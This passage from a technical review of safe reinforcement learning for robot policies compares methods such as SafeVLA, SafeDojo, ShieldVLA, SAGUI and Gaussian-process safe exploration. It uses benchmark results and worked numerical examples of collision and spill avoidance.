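Any safety filter can misjudge what is dangerous. The latent safety filter prevented spills from Skittles bags in new colours and on a black tablecloth, but not from bags of Classic or Peanut M&Ms, which are stiffer and hold sweets of different weights. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the image features generalised to the M&M bags but the learned predictions of movement did not. In a simpler driving test, they left all right turns out of the world model's data. The filter classified some states as unsafe even though the car could have escaped by turning right.

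Recovery RL recorded two kinds of such errors. In the ordinary block task, the recovery policy was already in control during more than 95% of the violations. The critic had detected the danger, perhaps too late, and the recovery policy could not avert it. On the da Vinci robot, the recovery policy was inactive at every violation, so the critic had not detected the danger. A human supervisor called in when the critic detects danger could have helped in the block task, but would not have been called on the robot.

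Ahmed and Begum tested a common method for detecting when a robot faces a situation it can't handle. The method trains five copies of a policy and treats disagreement among them as a warning. It predicted failure barely better than chance, because the copies tended to choose the same wrong action.

A joint policy also learns about danger from limited data, so it is no better protected. Its errors are harder to find because what it has learned about danger is mixed with what it has learned about the task, whereas an engineer can test a filter alone and replace it. But as Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge, a least intrusive filter lets the task policy reach the limit of what is safe and intervenes only at the last moment. With the Classic M&Ms, their filter began to act before the spill but could not stop it. A policy that had learned to carry the bag by its open end would have had more room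 for error.

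## Adding safety constraints after imitation pretraining

Designers who fine-tune an imitation-trained policy under a cost budget want to teach the policy that kind of caution directly, so that it needs no filter. Their main argument for imitating first is that it takes fewer resources, because demonstrations teach the task efficiently and reinforcement learning only has to change how a working policy does it.

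A working policy also makes the safety cost more informative. Suppose a pretrained arm delivers the box in eight of sixteen attempts and breaks a glass in two of those eight. Comparing the six clean deliveries with the other two shows what to avoid, which is information the demonstrations lack. Training can favour the six clean deliveries without the arm first having to learn how to push a box. The arm would also lose reward it already earns if it stood still, so the reward discourages excessive caution from the first update.

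### How often VLA models succeed unsafely

*SafeVLA-Bench* gives the most complete account of the safety violations that need fixing. It keeps the tasks and success tests of two existing simulated benchmarks and checks the recorded runs for eight kinds of violation, including contact forces above 200 newtons, moving an object not involved in the task by more than 5 mm, and tilting a carried object by more than 15°. It skips a check when the task requires that violation, such as tilting a bottle to put it in a wine rack.

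On LIBERO, a set of tabletop tasks, fifteen of eighteen policies succeeded in more than 90% of runs, but each of those fifteen broke at least one rule in 18% to 28% of its runs. On the kitchen tasks of RoboCasa-365, between 38% and 56% of each policy's successes were unsafe. In a small trial on a real robot arm, four of 26 successes were unsafe.

The stronger models in *ForesightSafety-VLA* were also safer, and the paper suggests that safety is better understood as part of a policy's competence in perception and control than as a constraint designers can add later. That would make a separate safety phase less important, but the RoboCasa results count against it. Among five policies tested on the same starting conditions, success ranged from 43% to 82%, while the share of safe runs stayed between 49% and 52%. On LIBERO, success and safety were somewhat correlated, but only weakly among policies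 tested on the same set of tasks.

Reinforcement learning by itself doesn't help either. Two of the LIBERO policies were trained with it after imitation, and they broke a rule in 22% and 24% of their runs, about as often as the policies trained only by imitation.

The absolute rates depend on the benchmark's thresholds, and 5 mm is a strict limit for a bystander object. Some violations may also be unavoidable. When the task was to move an object from a drawer to the counter, every successful run of every policy broke a rule. Fine-tuning can't remove a violation that the task requires, so somebody has to check whether the task can be done without breaking a rule.

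When a policy can already do a task safely, a little more training can make it do so more often. *SafeVLA-Bench* tested this with π0.5, which already succeeded in 99.5% of runs on one group of tasks. From 1,600 runs, it built 607 pairs of successful runs that began in the same state, with only one run in each pair being safe. The policy was then trained to prefer the safe run. Averaged over three training runs, the share of safe runs rose from 85.0% to 90.8%, while success fell slightly to 98.7%. The method had no cost budget, but the result supports the idea that the policy could already succeed safely and needed only a signal to favor safe behavior.

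### SafeVLA

In *SafeVLA*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied a full constrained Markov decision process to a VLA model, which they describe as the first systematic attempt to do so. The model controls a simulated mobile robot that has to find an object, pick one up, or do both in turn.

Their first step is to provoke unsafe behaviour, because a policy that never meets a hazard in training incurs no cost from it. They draw on 150,000 computer-generated indoor scenes and a library of 800,000 objects, and they pay particular attention to five situations:

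- narrow corners where the robot gets stuck or collides repeatedly
- obstacles that the robot has seen but that are now out of view
- fragile objects crowded around the one it should pick up
- objects in precarious positions, such as a knife on the edge of a table
- dangerous equipment, such as a hot stove, that it must not touch

A violation visible in a single step, such as touching the stove, adds a cost of 1 at that step. Other violations are visible only over a sequence of steps. If the robot bumps a table and the knife falls three steps later, the whole sequence gets a single cost of 1, recorded at its last step. The learning algorithm then has to link that cost to the earlier bump. Zhang and colleagues leave better ways of doing this to future work.

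Training uses the standard Lagrangian method, with a multiplier for each constraint. The starting point and the scale are new. The table gives success rates, which include unsafe successes, followed by the average cost per episode. FLaRe fine-tunes an imitation-trained policy with reinforcement learning for task performance, and FLaRe-RS is a variant that uses reward shaping to include safety in the reward.

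| Method | Find | Pick up | Find and pick up |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPOC-DINOv2 (imitation only) | 43.0%; 13.5 | 86.0%; 10.3 | 14.0%; 14.0 |
| FLaRe | 82.2%; 12.4 | 91.2%; 7.1 | 60.5%; 43.4 |
| FLaRe-RS | 75.0%; 4.8 | 91.8%; 7.5 | 45.0%; 18.2 |
| SafeVLA | 86.5%; 1.9 | 92.8%; 0.4 | 63.7%; 8.1 |

Zhang and colleagues report in their abstract a cost 83.58% lower than that of the best earlier method and a success rate 3.85% higher. The first figure compares SafeVLA's total cost over the three tasks with FLaRe's, and more than two thirds of FLaRe's total comes from the combined task. The second is a relative increase, equal to about three percentage points.

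Comparing SafeVLA with FLaRe-RS may be more informative, since both methods try to make the robot safe. FLaRe-RS's reward shaping reduced the cost on two tasks but also reduced success on them, and it did not reduce the cost on the pick-up task. SafeVLA had lower costs and higher success on all three. The combined task also shows the risk of fine-tuning for reward alone, since FLaRe succeeded four times as often as the imitation-only policy but its cost was three times as high.

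SafeVLA still averaged eight violations per episode on that task. Hu and colleagues, who developed the AEGIS filter, object that this kind of training treats safety as a soft objective and that nothing enforces it once the robot is running. They overlook the adjustable multiplier when they describe the method as a reward penalty, but they are right about enforcement. A policy that averages eight violations per episode needs more training or a filter before anyone should rely on it near a hot stove.

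### Learning from groups of attempts

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) does without the value networks that PPO-Lagrangian needs. It lets the policy make several attempts from the same starting point and compares each attempt with the others. With $r_i$ for the reward of attempt $i$, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ for the mean and standard deviation over the group, the advantage is

$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu(r)}{\sigma(r)}$$

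Training then makes every action in an above-average attempt more likely and every action in a below-average attempt less likely, within the same clipping limits as PPO. The method suits large VLA models because it doesn't require training another network to predict returns from camera images.

The constrained form adds a safety cost $c_i$ for each attempt and a Lagrange multiplier $\eta$:

$$\hat A_i^{\text{safe}} = \frac{r_i - \mu(r)}{\sigma(r)} - \eta\,\frac{c_i - \mu(c)}{\sigma(c)}$$

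*SafeDojo* (2026), which uses this formula, credits the idea to *Constrained GRPO*, a paper by Girgis and colleagues from the same year. Suppose the arm makes four attempts at pushing the box past the glasses. Reward is 1 for delivering the box, and cost is 1 for breaking a glass. Both have a mean and standard deviation of 0.5.

| Attempt | Reward | Cost | Reward advantage | Cost advantage | Combined, $\eta = 0.5$ | Combined, $\eta = 2$ |
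|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short way, glass broken | 1 | 1 | +1 | +1 | +0.5 | −1 |
| Detour, no damage | 1 | 0 | +1 | −1 | +1.5 | +3 |
| Box stuck, glass broken | 0 | 1 | −1 | +1 | −1.5 | −3 |
| Arm stays at rest | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −0.5 | +1 |

The detour does best under both multipliers. With $\eta = 0.5$, training also makes the short way more likely, even though the short way breaks a glass. With $\eta = 2$, training makes the short way less likely, but it also makes the arm more likely to stay at rest.

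A simpler method would subtract the cost first, giving $\tilde r_i = r_i - \lambda c_i$, and normalise the result. The advantage would then be

$$\frac{\tilde r_i - \mu(\tilde r)}{\sigma(\tilde r)} = \frac{\sigma(r)\,\hat A_i^r - \lambda\,\sigma(c)\,\hat A_i^c}{\sigma(\tilde r)}$$

where $\hat A_i^r$ and $\hat A_i^c$ are the separately normalised advantages for reward and cost. The real weight of safety against reward is now $\lambda\,\sigma(c)/\sigma(r)$, so it depends on how widely rewards and costs happen to vary within each group.

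In the example, $\lambda = 0.5$ gives the short way an advantage of +0.45. If the designer counts ten unsafe steps for each broken glass instead of one, the short way's advantage becomes −0.78, and staying at rest gets +0.78. The arm's behaviour is the same, but training now discourages the short way instead of encouraging it. Separate normalisation gives the same advantages in both cases, so $\eta$ keeps the same meaning.

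Separate normalisation also has drawbacks. If every attempt in a group breaks a glass, all the cost advantages are zero, so the group provides no training signal for safety, however high $\eta$ rises. If the costs differ only by measurement noise, dividing by their tiny standard deviation turns the noise into full-sized advantages. Rare failures, by contrast, carry extra weight. A single breakage in a group of sixteen has a cost advantage of about 3.9, compared with 1 for each breakage when there are eight.

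### SafeDojo

Each update uses sixteen attempts. On a real robot, these would cause many collisions, so SafeDojo runs them in a world model that predicts video.

1. The VLA model, a version of OpenVLA-OFT, receives an instruction and a camera image and proposes eight small movements.
2. The world model predicts the eight images that would follow. The VLA model proposes its next eight movements from the last predicted image, and so on until the attempt ends. This happens sixteen times from the same start.
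3. A success classifier scores every predicted image according to whether the task looks complete. The average score is the reward $r_i$, so finishing early earns more.
4. A contact predictor estimates the probability that each proposed movement will touch the obstacle. The cost $c_i$ is the average of the sixteen highest probabilities.
5. The multiplier moves by $0.05 \times (\text{average cost} - 0.2)$, where 0.2 is the budget, and the policy learns from the combined advantages.

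Step 4 averages only the sixteen highest probabilities because collisions are short. If the predictor gives a probability of 0.9 for 16 of the 240 steps in an attempt and zero for the rest, the average over the whole attempt is 0.06, while the average over the sixteen highest is 0.9.

For each group of tasks, SafeDojo trained the world model and the contact predictor on 1,500 simulated runs, half of them with collisions. Errors accumulate when a world model builds on its own predictions, so SafeDojo sometimes froze the input images during training to teach the model to cope with imperfect ones. On new data, the contact predictor ranked a step with contact above one without it 91% to 97% of the time.

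The tests used SafeLIBERO, the benchmark with added obstacles on which Hu and colleagues had tested AEGIS. The obstacle is near the target object on Level I, and further away but in the path of the movement on Level II. All methods started from the same policy, which had learned from collision-free demonstrations, and trained only on Level I. The first five columns of figures give the safe success rate on Level I in per cent.

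| Method | Spatial | Goal | Object | Long | Average | Level I, all successes | Level II, safe success | Level II, all successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 22.5 | 73.5 | 26.0 | 34.0 | 39.00 | 52.12 | 43.38 | 52.12 |
| AEGIS | 26.5 | 56.5 | 20.0 | 11.0 | 28.50 | 32.38 | 30.50 | 33.13 |
| PPO | 28.0 | 73.0 | 27.0 | 31.5 | 39.88 | 54.12 | 43.25 | 52.12 |
| SafeVLA | 34.5 | 79.5 | 35.0 | 31.0 | 45.00 | 54.25 | 49.50 | 56.50 |
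| WMPO | 41.0 | 71.5 | 37.5 | 29.5 | 44.88 | 60.62 | 46.12 | 55.75 |
| WoVR | 40.0 | 65.5 | 14.0 | 31.0 | 37.62 | 50.62 | 44.00 | 50.12 |
| SafeDojo | 51.5 | 78.5 | 49.0 | 34.0 | 53.25 | 64.50 | 49.62 | 57.00 |

PPO, WMPO and WoVR use reinforcement learning without a safety constraint, and WMPO and WoVR do so inside a world model. Careful demonstrations are not enough to prevent collisions. The supervised model collided in 36% of its Level I runs, although none of its demonstrations contained a collision.

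SafeDojo's lead of 8.25 points over SafeVLA on Level I comes mainly from finishing more tasks. About 17% of each method's successes involved a collision. Averaged over the sixteen tasks, SafeDojo avoided collisions in 73% of runs and SafeVLA in 71%. AEGIS avoided them in 82% but finished far fewer tasks.

SafeDojo's lead over SafeVLA almost disappeared on Level II, where SafeDojo had 49.62% safe successes and SafeVLA had 49.50%. If each task had 50 runs, as the rounding of the results suggests, the difference is one run in 800. SafeVLA gained 6 points over the supervised model on both levels. SafeDojo gained 14 points on Level I but only 6 on Level II, where the obstacles were in new places.

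None of the methods improved on the supervised model's 34% safe success rate on the long Level I tasks. SafeDojo matched it, and SafeVLA did slightly worse. These tasks require two placements in a row, which gives errors more time to accumulate in the policy's movements and the world model's predictions.

SafeDojo's developers ran all the rival methods themselves, so the results call for some caution. AEGIS had raised π0.5's success rate in Hu and colleagues' own tests, but here it lowered OpenVLA-OFT's from 52% to 32%. This may be because the policies differ, or because AEGIS was set up less carefully here. SafeDojo and WMPO also trained a separate policy for every task, while WoVR trained one for each group of four tasks. Still, the shared starting policy and equal number of policy updates make this comparison fairer than one between results from separate papers.

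On real robot arms, SafeDojo completed 35 of 50 runs without touching the obstacle, compared with 18 for SafeVLA and 5 for the supervised model. The difference is large even for so few runs. Each of the five tasks had ten runs, and the only obstacle was a box.

### A multiplier that hardly moves

If the multiplier is adjustable, designers shouldn't have to search for the right penalty weight. SafeDojo tested this by varying the multiplier's starting value on one Level I task.

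| Starting value of $\eta$ | All successes | Safe successes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46% | 38% |
| 0.2 | 74% | 58% |
| 0.3 | 60% | 48% |
| 0.6 | 36% | 26% |

The multiplier's starting value mattered a lot because fine-tuning was short. If the average cost exceeds the budget by 0.1, the multiplier rises by 0.005 per update. SafeDojo made only 20 to 100 updates, so at that rate the multiplier would move by 0.1 to 0.5 in total. In a separate test with a starting value of 0.3, a fixed multiplier gave 46% safe successes and an adaptive one gave 48%, a difference of about one test run.

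The budget had little influence on the final policy either. The policy's average predicted cost was 0.101, about half of what the budget allows, so the update rule was lowering the multiplier by then. SafeDojo therefore worked much like a penalty with a well-chosen weight. The main results used 0.2, and the task in this test is one of the sixteen in the results table. This overlap can explain only a small part of the lead over SafeVLA, since SafeDojo's 20-point advantage on this task adds 1.25 points to the average. A designer with a new robot would still have to find a good starting value, which is some of the work the multiplier was supposed to save.

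### ShieldVLA

With a Lagrange multiplier, every update trades reward against safety, even for states where nothing is in danger. Tayal and Nambi (2026) argue in *ShieldVLA* that this makes policies needlessly cautious on long tasks.

Their method trains a safety critic $Q^s$ with a version of the reachability equation, so that a positive value means the robot can still avoid failure. The critic then decides which of two updates the policy receives:

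$$\text{objective} = \begin{cases} \text{task reward, as in PPO} & \text{if } Q^s(o, a) > \delta \\ \beta\, Q^s(o, a) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $o$ is the camera image, $a$ is the policy's average action, and $\delta$ is a small safety margin. When the arm is in open space, it learns only to push the box faster. When the critic's value for the arm's action drops to $\delta$ or below, the arm learns only to choose a safer action. The strength $\beta$ rises when the average cost is over budget, but it has no effect on updates in safe states. After training, the policy runs without the critic.

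The gate removes some of the benefit of joint optimisation. In the glass example, the arm chooses its side of the box while it could still avoid every glass. A critic that assumes the best possible later actions would rate that state as safe, so the arm would learn nothing about the glasses in that state. In three of the five test environments, ShieldVLA's critic instead assumes the policy's own next action, so it can detect the danger earlier.

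### Safety scores from a vision-language model

The critic needs a safety margin for every camera image, and labeling millions of images by hand is impractical. Tayal and Nambi instead use a vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-8B, to score each image from 0 to 1 on several narrow questions. For a wheeled robot there are five questions, with weights in parentheses: how close the nearest obstacle is (5), whether the robot is heading for it (4), whether they are touching (5), how much of it is hidden (2), and how little room there is to get around it (3).

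Suppose the answers are 0.6, 0.6, 0.3, 0 and 0.3, which give a weighted sum of 7.8 out of a possible 19. Tayal and Nambi convert this sum, $\rho$, into a margin using one label per episode, which records whether anything unsafe happened. They fit a logistic curve that predicts the label from $\rho$ and take $-(a\rho + b)$ as the margin, where $a$ and $b$ are the fitted constants. With $a = 0.5$ and $b = -5$, the image has a margin of 1.1 and counts as safe. A sum above 10 would make it unsafe. A larger model also examines pairs of images that the scores rank in the wrong order and proposes additional questions.

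The scores are weak evidence about any single image. On the navigation task from SafeVLA's benchmark, they ranked an image from an unsafe episode above one from a safe episode only 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That test is hard, since most images in an unsafe episode may show nothing dangerous. But on the wheeled robot, where the simulator supplied exact distances, the scores were still only moderately accurate, at 61% for images from before a collision.

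Replacing the scores with a plain collision signal gave mixed results. Success fell from 54% to 31% on the wheeled robot and from 45% to 25% on a reaching task, although costs also fell. Tayal and Nambi write that the plain signal ruined performance on three of four tasks, but in their table success hardly changed on the navigation task (68% to 65%) and rose on the object-fetching task (49% to 60%). The scores seem to help where a collision signal alone makes the robot too cautious, but they are not always worth the extra work.

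### Checking ShieldVLA's main claims

Tayal and Nambi report that ShieldVLA cuts safety cost by 57% on average and raises the success rate by 0.13 compared with SafeVLA. They count a run as a success only if the robot reaches its goal without any violation. Each table cell gives the success rate and average safety cost over 200 simulated episodes.

| Task | SafeVLA | ShieldVLA | Cut in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
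| Car seen from above | 22%; 2.66 | 32%; 1.30 | 51% |
| Wheeled robot | 34%; 14.6 | 54%; 6.90 | 53% |
| Safety-CHORES navigation | 59%; 1.82 | 68%; 1.44 | 21% |
| Safety-CHORES fetching | 34%; 8.98 | 49%; 5.50 | 39% |
| Arm reaching past a cylinder | 34%; 13.4 | 45%; 3.50 | 74% |

The claim about success is correct because the five increases average 13 percentage points. The table doesn't support the claim about cost. Total cost fell by 55%, and the average of the five reductions is 47%. ShieldVLA's cost with the simulated car is also given as zero in the text but 1.30 in the table. Despite these errors, ShieldVLA did better on both measures in all five tasks.

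ShieldVLA reduced cost least on Safety-CHORES, SafeVLA's own benchmark. The SafeVLA policies that Tayal and Nambi tested there had costs close to those in the original paper, 1.82 against 1.85 for navigation and 8.98 against 8.08 for fetching, so the comparison seems fair to SafeVLA. Tayal and Nambi also measured safe success, which the original results leave out. They found 34% safe success on fetching, where Zhang and colleagues had reported 64% success. If the two sets of test episodes are similar, nearly half of SafeVLA's successes on that task involve a violation.

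Tayal and Nambi also tested the gate separately. On the wheeled robot, they kept the same critic and safety scores but used them in a Lagrangian penalty that applied in every state. Compared with this penalty, the gate raised success from 33% to 54% and lowered the cost from 7.80 to 6.90. The gate therefore helped mainly by letting the robot finish the task more often, which fits their complaint about needless caution. This comparison covers a single task, and all the experiments with ShieldVLA were in simulation.

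ShieldVLA still had a lower cost than SafeVLA when Tayal and Nambi changed the colours and lighting. On the wheeled robot, changing both raised SafeVLA's cost from 14.6 to 22.7 and ShieldVLA's from 6.9 to 10.7. They attribute ShieldVLA's result to the critic, which they say becomes more cautious with unfamiliar images and steers the policy into recovery earlier. But they also say the critic does not run after training, so the caution must already be in the policy. A policy that has learned to stay farther from obstacles would show the same pattern.

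## Must an agent fail in order to learn to be safe?

Both SafeVLA and SQRL depend on failures during training. If learning to be safe always takes failures, training an untrained policy on a real robot will always break things, however good the algorithm is. The argument runs as follows:

1. An agent that starts from nothing has no basis for treating one action as safer than another.
2. It can gain such a basis only from failures or from prior knowledge, meaning anything the designers supply before learning starts.
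3. An agent that learns from scratch without prior knowledge will therefore fail.

### How much the argument proves

Suppose a robot arm's first move can go left or right, and one of these moves knocks over a glass. An untrained network cannot interpret the camera image, so it goes left with about the same probability $p$ wherever the glass stands. It knocks the glass over with probability $p$ if the glass is on the left and $1-p$ if it is on the right, and one of these probabilities is at least 0.5. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that nobody can certify a policy as safe without some assumption about how the world responds to actions.

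This rules out only a guarantee of safety, and the conclusion claims more than that. In the Safety Gymnasium tasks, for instance, the robot starts each episode away from all obstacles and could avoid every cost by standing still. An untrained policy that happened to stand still would never fail, but it wouldn't learn the task either. To earn reward, the robot has to move before it has learned to avoid the obstacles.

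Near misses seem to be an exception to the claim that only failures and prior knowledge can teach safety. A robot arm carrying a full glass of wine can detect the wine rising towards the rim and slow down before any spills. But it can treat this as a warning only if it assumes that moving a little faster brings the wine only a little closer to the rim. That assumption is prior knowledge, though far weaker than a list of dangerous speeds. The arm also needs a sensor that measures how close the wine is to the rim, because a safety cost that stays at 0 until wine reaches the table doesn't distinguish a near miss from a safe movement.

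So the premises hold if "prior knowledge" includes assumptions this weak. The argument also matters less when the budget allows some failures. With a budget of 25 unsafe steps per episode, an agent could in principle learn from its failures and stay within budget from the first episode, though the standard methods usually exceed the budget.

### Over budget at the start

A Lagrange multiplier reacts only to violations that have already happened. Starting with a high multiplier doesn't fully solve this, because a large penalty for collisions helps little until the agent has learned which actions cause them. CPO has the same difficulty. If the untrained policy exceeds the safety limit, CPO can only reduce the violation step by step.

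For example, suppose an agent takes an average of $20 + 40e^{-n/100}$ unsafe steps in episode $n$, with a budget of 25. The average starts at 60 and comes within budget after about 208 episodes. By then the agent has taken about 2,500 more unsafe steps than the budget allowed. If training lasts 2,000 episodes, the average over the whole run is 22, so both the final cost and the run's average are within budget despite the early excess.

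In *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration*, Yang, Simão and colleagues (2023) looked for this excess in three navigation tasks built with Safety Gym. A robot had to reach a goal while avoiding hazards, in episodes of up to 1,000 steps. The researchers trained each method ten times.

| Task | Robot and obstacles | What changes between episodes | Cost budget | Training epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
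| Static | Point robot, one hazard | Neither hazard nor goal | 5 | 50 |
| Semi-dynamic | Car, four hazards, four vases | The goal's position | 8 | 100 |
| Dynamic | Point robot, eight hazards, one vase | All positions | 25 | 150 |

CPO and a Lagrangian version of SAC both exceeded the budget at the start of training. They came within it later on the two easier tasks, but not on the dynamic one.

So that training would start from a safe policy, Yang and colleagues pretrained both methods under the safety constraint, with a reward for moving about instead of reaching the goal. This did not make later training any safer, and sometimes it made the results worse. The one clear benefit was on the static task, where pretraining greatly improved the policy that CPO learned.

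Yang and colleagues suspect that the pretrained networks had trouble adapting to a new reward. This was especially visible with SAC, which also kept a network trained to predict the old reward. Another explanation is that a safe starting policy stays safe only until the first updates change it. The reaching task in *CRAX* provides similar evidence, since nearly all methods exceeded the limit after transfer. Both results come from simulated tasks and policies trained by reinforcement learning, but they suggest that a safe starting policy is not enough to keep later training safe.

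### A guide that stays in use

The same kind of pretrained policy did help when Yang and colleagues left it unchanged and kept using it during later training. In their method, SAGUI, a policy called the guide first learns to explore safely in a controlled environment where failures are acceptable. The guide has no task to complete. It is rewarded for the distance it moves at each step, plus a bonus for random behaviour, and it has to keep within a cost budget. A second policy, the student, then learns the real task with the guide's help.

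The guide receives the same inputs as the student, except for the goal readings. Yang and colleagues prove that the guide stays within budget on the real task if its own budget is no higher than the real one and the missing readings don't affect future costs. The goal's position doesn't affect those costs, but a new kind of obstacle that the guide's sensors don't register would.

The student receives the reward

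$$r(s,a) + \beta \log \pi_{\text{guide}}(a \mid s)$$

plus a bonus for randomness, where $\beta$ is the Lagrange multiplier for safety. Suppose the guide would turn away from a hazard with probability 0.5 and drive on with probability 0.05. With $\beta = 2$, turning away is worth 4.6 more to the student than driving on, apart from the task reward. Once the student is safe and $\beta$ has fallen to 0.1, the difference is only 0.23. The student therefore imitates the guide while it is over budget and concentrates on the task afterwards.

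The guide also chooses some of the actions during training. In the more successful version of SAGUI, the student acts until the first unsafe step of an episode, and the guide controls the rest. This version stayed within budget throughout training on all three tasks, while a version that gradually handed control from guide to student exceeded the budget on the two harder tasks. The only other method to stay within budget throughout training, EGPO, relied on an expert that had already learned the target task, and its final policy was not safe without that expert.

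The method needed both the guide and the student to act during training. In a test on the static task, a student that acted without the guide violated the constraint early on. When only the guide acted, training was safe but the student did not learn a good, safe policy, presumably because it never saw the results of its own choices.

The successful version still needs a failure before the guide takes over. That is acceptable with a budget of 5 or 25 unsafe steps, but if the agent were handling a wine glass, the guide would take control just after the glass broke. Yang and colleagues also leave out the failures that occurred while the guide was learning, arguing that these happened in a controlled environment and that one guide can serve many tasks. Their results therefore support the premise that safe learning needs prior knowledge, as Yang and colleagues say themselves.

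### Expanding a known safe region

If safety can be measured and changes smoothly, an agent can start from one action known to be safe and work outwards. Gaussian processes make this precise. A Gaussian process predicts an unknown function from a few measurements and gives each prediction an error range, which widens with distance from the measurements. With $x_1, \dots, x_n$ for the points measured so far and $y$ for the list of results, the prediction $\mu$ and its standard deviation $\sigma$ are

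$$\mu(x) = k(x)^\top K^{-1} y, \qquad \sigma^2(x) = 1 - k(x)^\top K^{-1} k(x)$$

if there is no measurement noise and the function is assumed to vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. The kernel describes how closely the values at two points are related, here $\exp(-(x-x')^2/2\ell^2)$. The vector $k(x)$ contains the kernel between $x$ and each measured point, and the matrix $K$ contains it between all pairs of measured points. The length scale $\ell$ sets how quickly the function can change.

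The arm with the full wine glass has to learn its margin at each speed $x$, which is the distance in centimetres between the wine and the rim. The true margin is $2 - x^2/200$, so wine spills above 20 cm/s. The arm starts with only the margin at rest, 2 cm, and the assumption that $\ell = 10$ cm/s. It treats a speed as safe if $\mu(x) - 2\sigma(x) \ge 0$, that is, if even a pessimistic estimate of the margin predicts no spill.

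After the measurement at rest, the pessimistic estimate is $2k - 2\sqrt{1-k^2}$, where $k$ is the kernel between $x$ and 0. This is at least zero as long as $k \ge 0.707$, which holds up to 8.3 cm/s. The arm then tries a speed inside the safe region, measures the margin and calculates again:

| New speed tried (cm/s) | Margin measured (cm) | Speeds now certified as safe (cm/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 0 to 8.3 |
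| 8 | 1.68 | 0 to 14.6 |
| 14 | 1.02 | 0 to 19.0 |
| 19 | 0.20 | 0 to 19.9 |

In three trials, the arm gets close to the true limit without spilling anything. The agent has learned where failure begins without ever failing, so a small amount of the right knowledge can replace many accidents.

The safety guarantee depends mainly on the smoothness assumption. If the wine resonates and spills in a narrow band around 12 cm/s, the arm could still choose 12 as its next speed after measuring at 0 and 8, because the calculation has certified every speed up to 14.6. A length scale of 5 would have been more cautious, certifying only speeds up to 4.2 cm/s at first. But the arm doesn't yet have the measurements needed to determine the right length scale, so the designer has to know something about how wine behaves in a glass.

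SNO-MDP, a method Wachi and Sui published in 2020, extends this idea from single actions to movement between states. The agent starts in a set of states known to be safe, expands the set of states it can certify as safe, and then maximises reward within that set. It has to know how each action changes its state, and it uses the Gaussian process only to estimate the unknown safety and reward. Vignola and colleagues place SNO-MDP among methods that have strong guarantees in small, finite state spaces but are hard to extend to continuous ones.

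### Planning for every plausible world

Vignola and colleagues drop the assumption that the agent knows how its actions change the state. Their method, SBSRL, uses a Gaussian process to model the dynamics and draws $M$ sample functions $f^1, \dots, f^M$ from it, each a plausible version of the physics. As data comes in, the method clips the samples to the range that the data still allows. Each episode then uses the policy that solves

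$$\max_\pi J_r(\pi, \mu) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi, f^m) \le d - \Delta_\zeta \;\text{ for all } m, \quad J_\sigma(\pi, \mu) \ge d_\sigma$$

Here $J_r$ and $J_c$ are expected total reward and cost, $\mu$ is the best current prediction of the dynamics, and $\Delta_\zeta$ is a safety margin. A robot arm that doesn't know how slippery the table is would have to find a push that is safe at every plausible level of friction. The last constraint makes the agent visit situations where the model's predictions are uncertain, so that it keeps learning. Learning stops when no safe policy is informative enough to satisfy that constraint.

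The guarantee is that, with probability at least $1-2\delta$, every policy used during training has an expected cost within the budget. For $\delta = 0.05$, this probability is at least 90%. A single episode can still exceed the budget, because the limit applies to the average cost.

Much of the guarantee's strength comes from what the designer has to know in advance. The true dynamics may differ from a known starting model only by a smooth function whose size has a known bound $B$. At least one policy must be safe, with some margin, under all dynamics within that bound, and the noise must be Gaussian. Convergence to a good policy requires further smoothness conditions. Even under these conditions, SBSRL finds only the best policy it can reach by gradually changing the starting policy while staying safe. If the arm starts with a safe route to the left of the glasses, and all the routes between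 it and a safe route on the right hit the glasses, the arm may never discover the route on the right.

The theory also asks for a very large number of samples. At least one must lie within a small distance $\zeta$ of the true dynamics everywhere, which requires

$$M \ge \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln\!\big(1 - e^{-d_x(B^2/2 + \phi(\zeta))}\big)}$$

where $d_x$ is the number of state variables and $\phi(\zeta)$ grows as $\zeta$ shrinks. With $d_x = 4$, $B = 2$ and $\delta = 0.05$, this is about 8,900 samples even if $\phi$ is zero. The experiments used 30. Vignola and colleagues accept that the bound can be large and report that far fewer samples are enough in practice, but the guarantee then no longer covers the system they tested.

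In tests on two simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum and swinging up a pole on a cart, with five training runs each, neither the version used in the main experiments nor the version that the theory describes violated its constraint. A third version, which draws new samples after every episode, had no violations with the pendulum but small ones on the cart task. In the worst test episode of each cart run, the accumulated cost exceeded the limit of 1.5 by 0.025 on average. A version that applied the constraint only to the best prediction of the dynamics violated it in both tasks, so planning for several possible dynamics did help.

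Vignola and colleagues also tried the method on a remote-controlled racing car that had to drive round a stack of tyres. They replaced the Gaussian process with an ensemble of neural networks, to which the proofs don't apply, and first trained the ensemble on recorded drives. Over three runs, the car improved on its starting policy and stayed safe, while the version that relied on an average prediction had higher collision costs. This is encouraging for real machines, although the car began with a policy and a model trained on recorded drives.

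### Learning only from safe behaviour

In Safe-Support Q-Learning, Lim and colleagues collect all the training data with a behaviour policy they assume to be safe, so the learning policy causes no failures during training. But safe data gives the agent no evidence that other actions are dangerous, and it may overestimate their value.

Their remedy is to weight each action by its probability under the behaviour policy. The final policy is

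$$\pi(a \mid s) \propto \tilde\pi_b(a \mid s)\, e^{Q(s,a)/\lambda}$$

where $Q$ is the learned value of the action, $\lambda$ sets the strength of the weighting, and $\tilde\pi_b$ is the behaviour policy with a small probability added to every action. That small addition means the weighting discourages unfamiliar actions without forbidding them. Suppose $\tilde\pi_b$ gives the detour round the glasses a probability of 0.995 and the short way past them 0.005. If the network overestimates the short way so badly that its value is $5\lambda$ above the detour's, the final policy takes the short way 43% of the time.

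Lim and colleagues prove that their learning rule has exactly one solution, but not that this solution is safe. Safety during training follows entirely from the assumption about the behaviour policy, and they concede that in practice this policy may have a small chance of reaching unsafe states.

One of the method's two small test problems is FrozenLake, in which an agent must cross a grid of 16 squares without falling into a hole. The hand-written behaviour policy never chose a move into a hole, so the agent never fell in training, but it still learned to reach the goal more often than the behaviour policy did. It helps that untried moves into holes keep their initial value of zero, which is the lowest possible value because the only reward is 1 for reaching the goal. In a task with a reward of −1 per step, zero would be the highest value, and the agent would tend to favour these untried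 moves.

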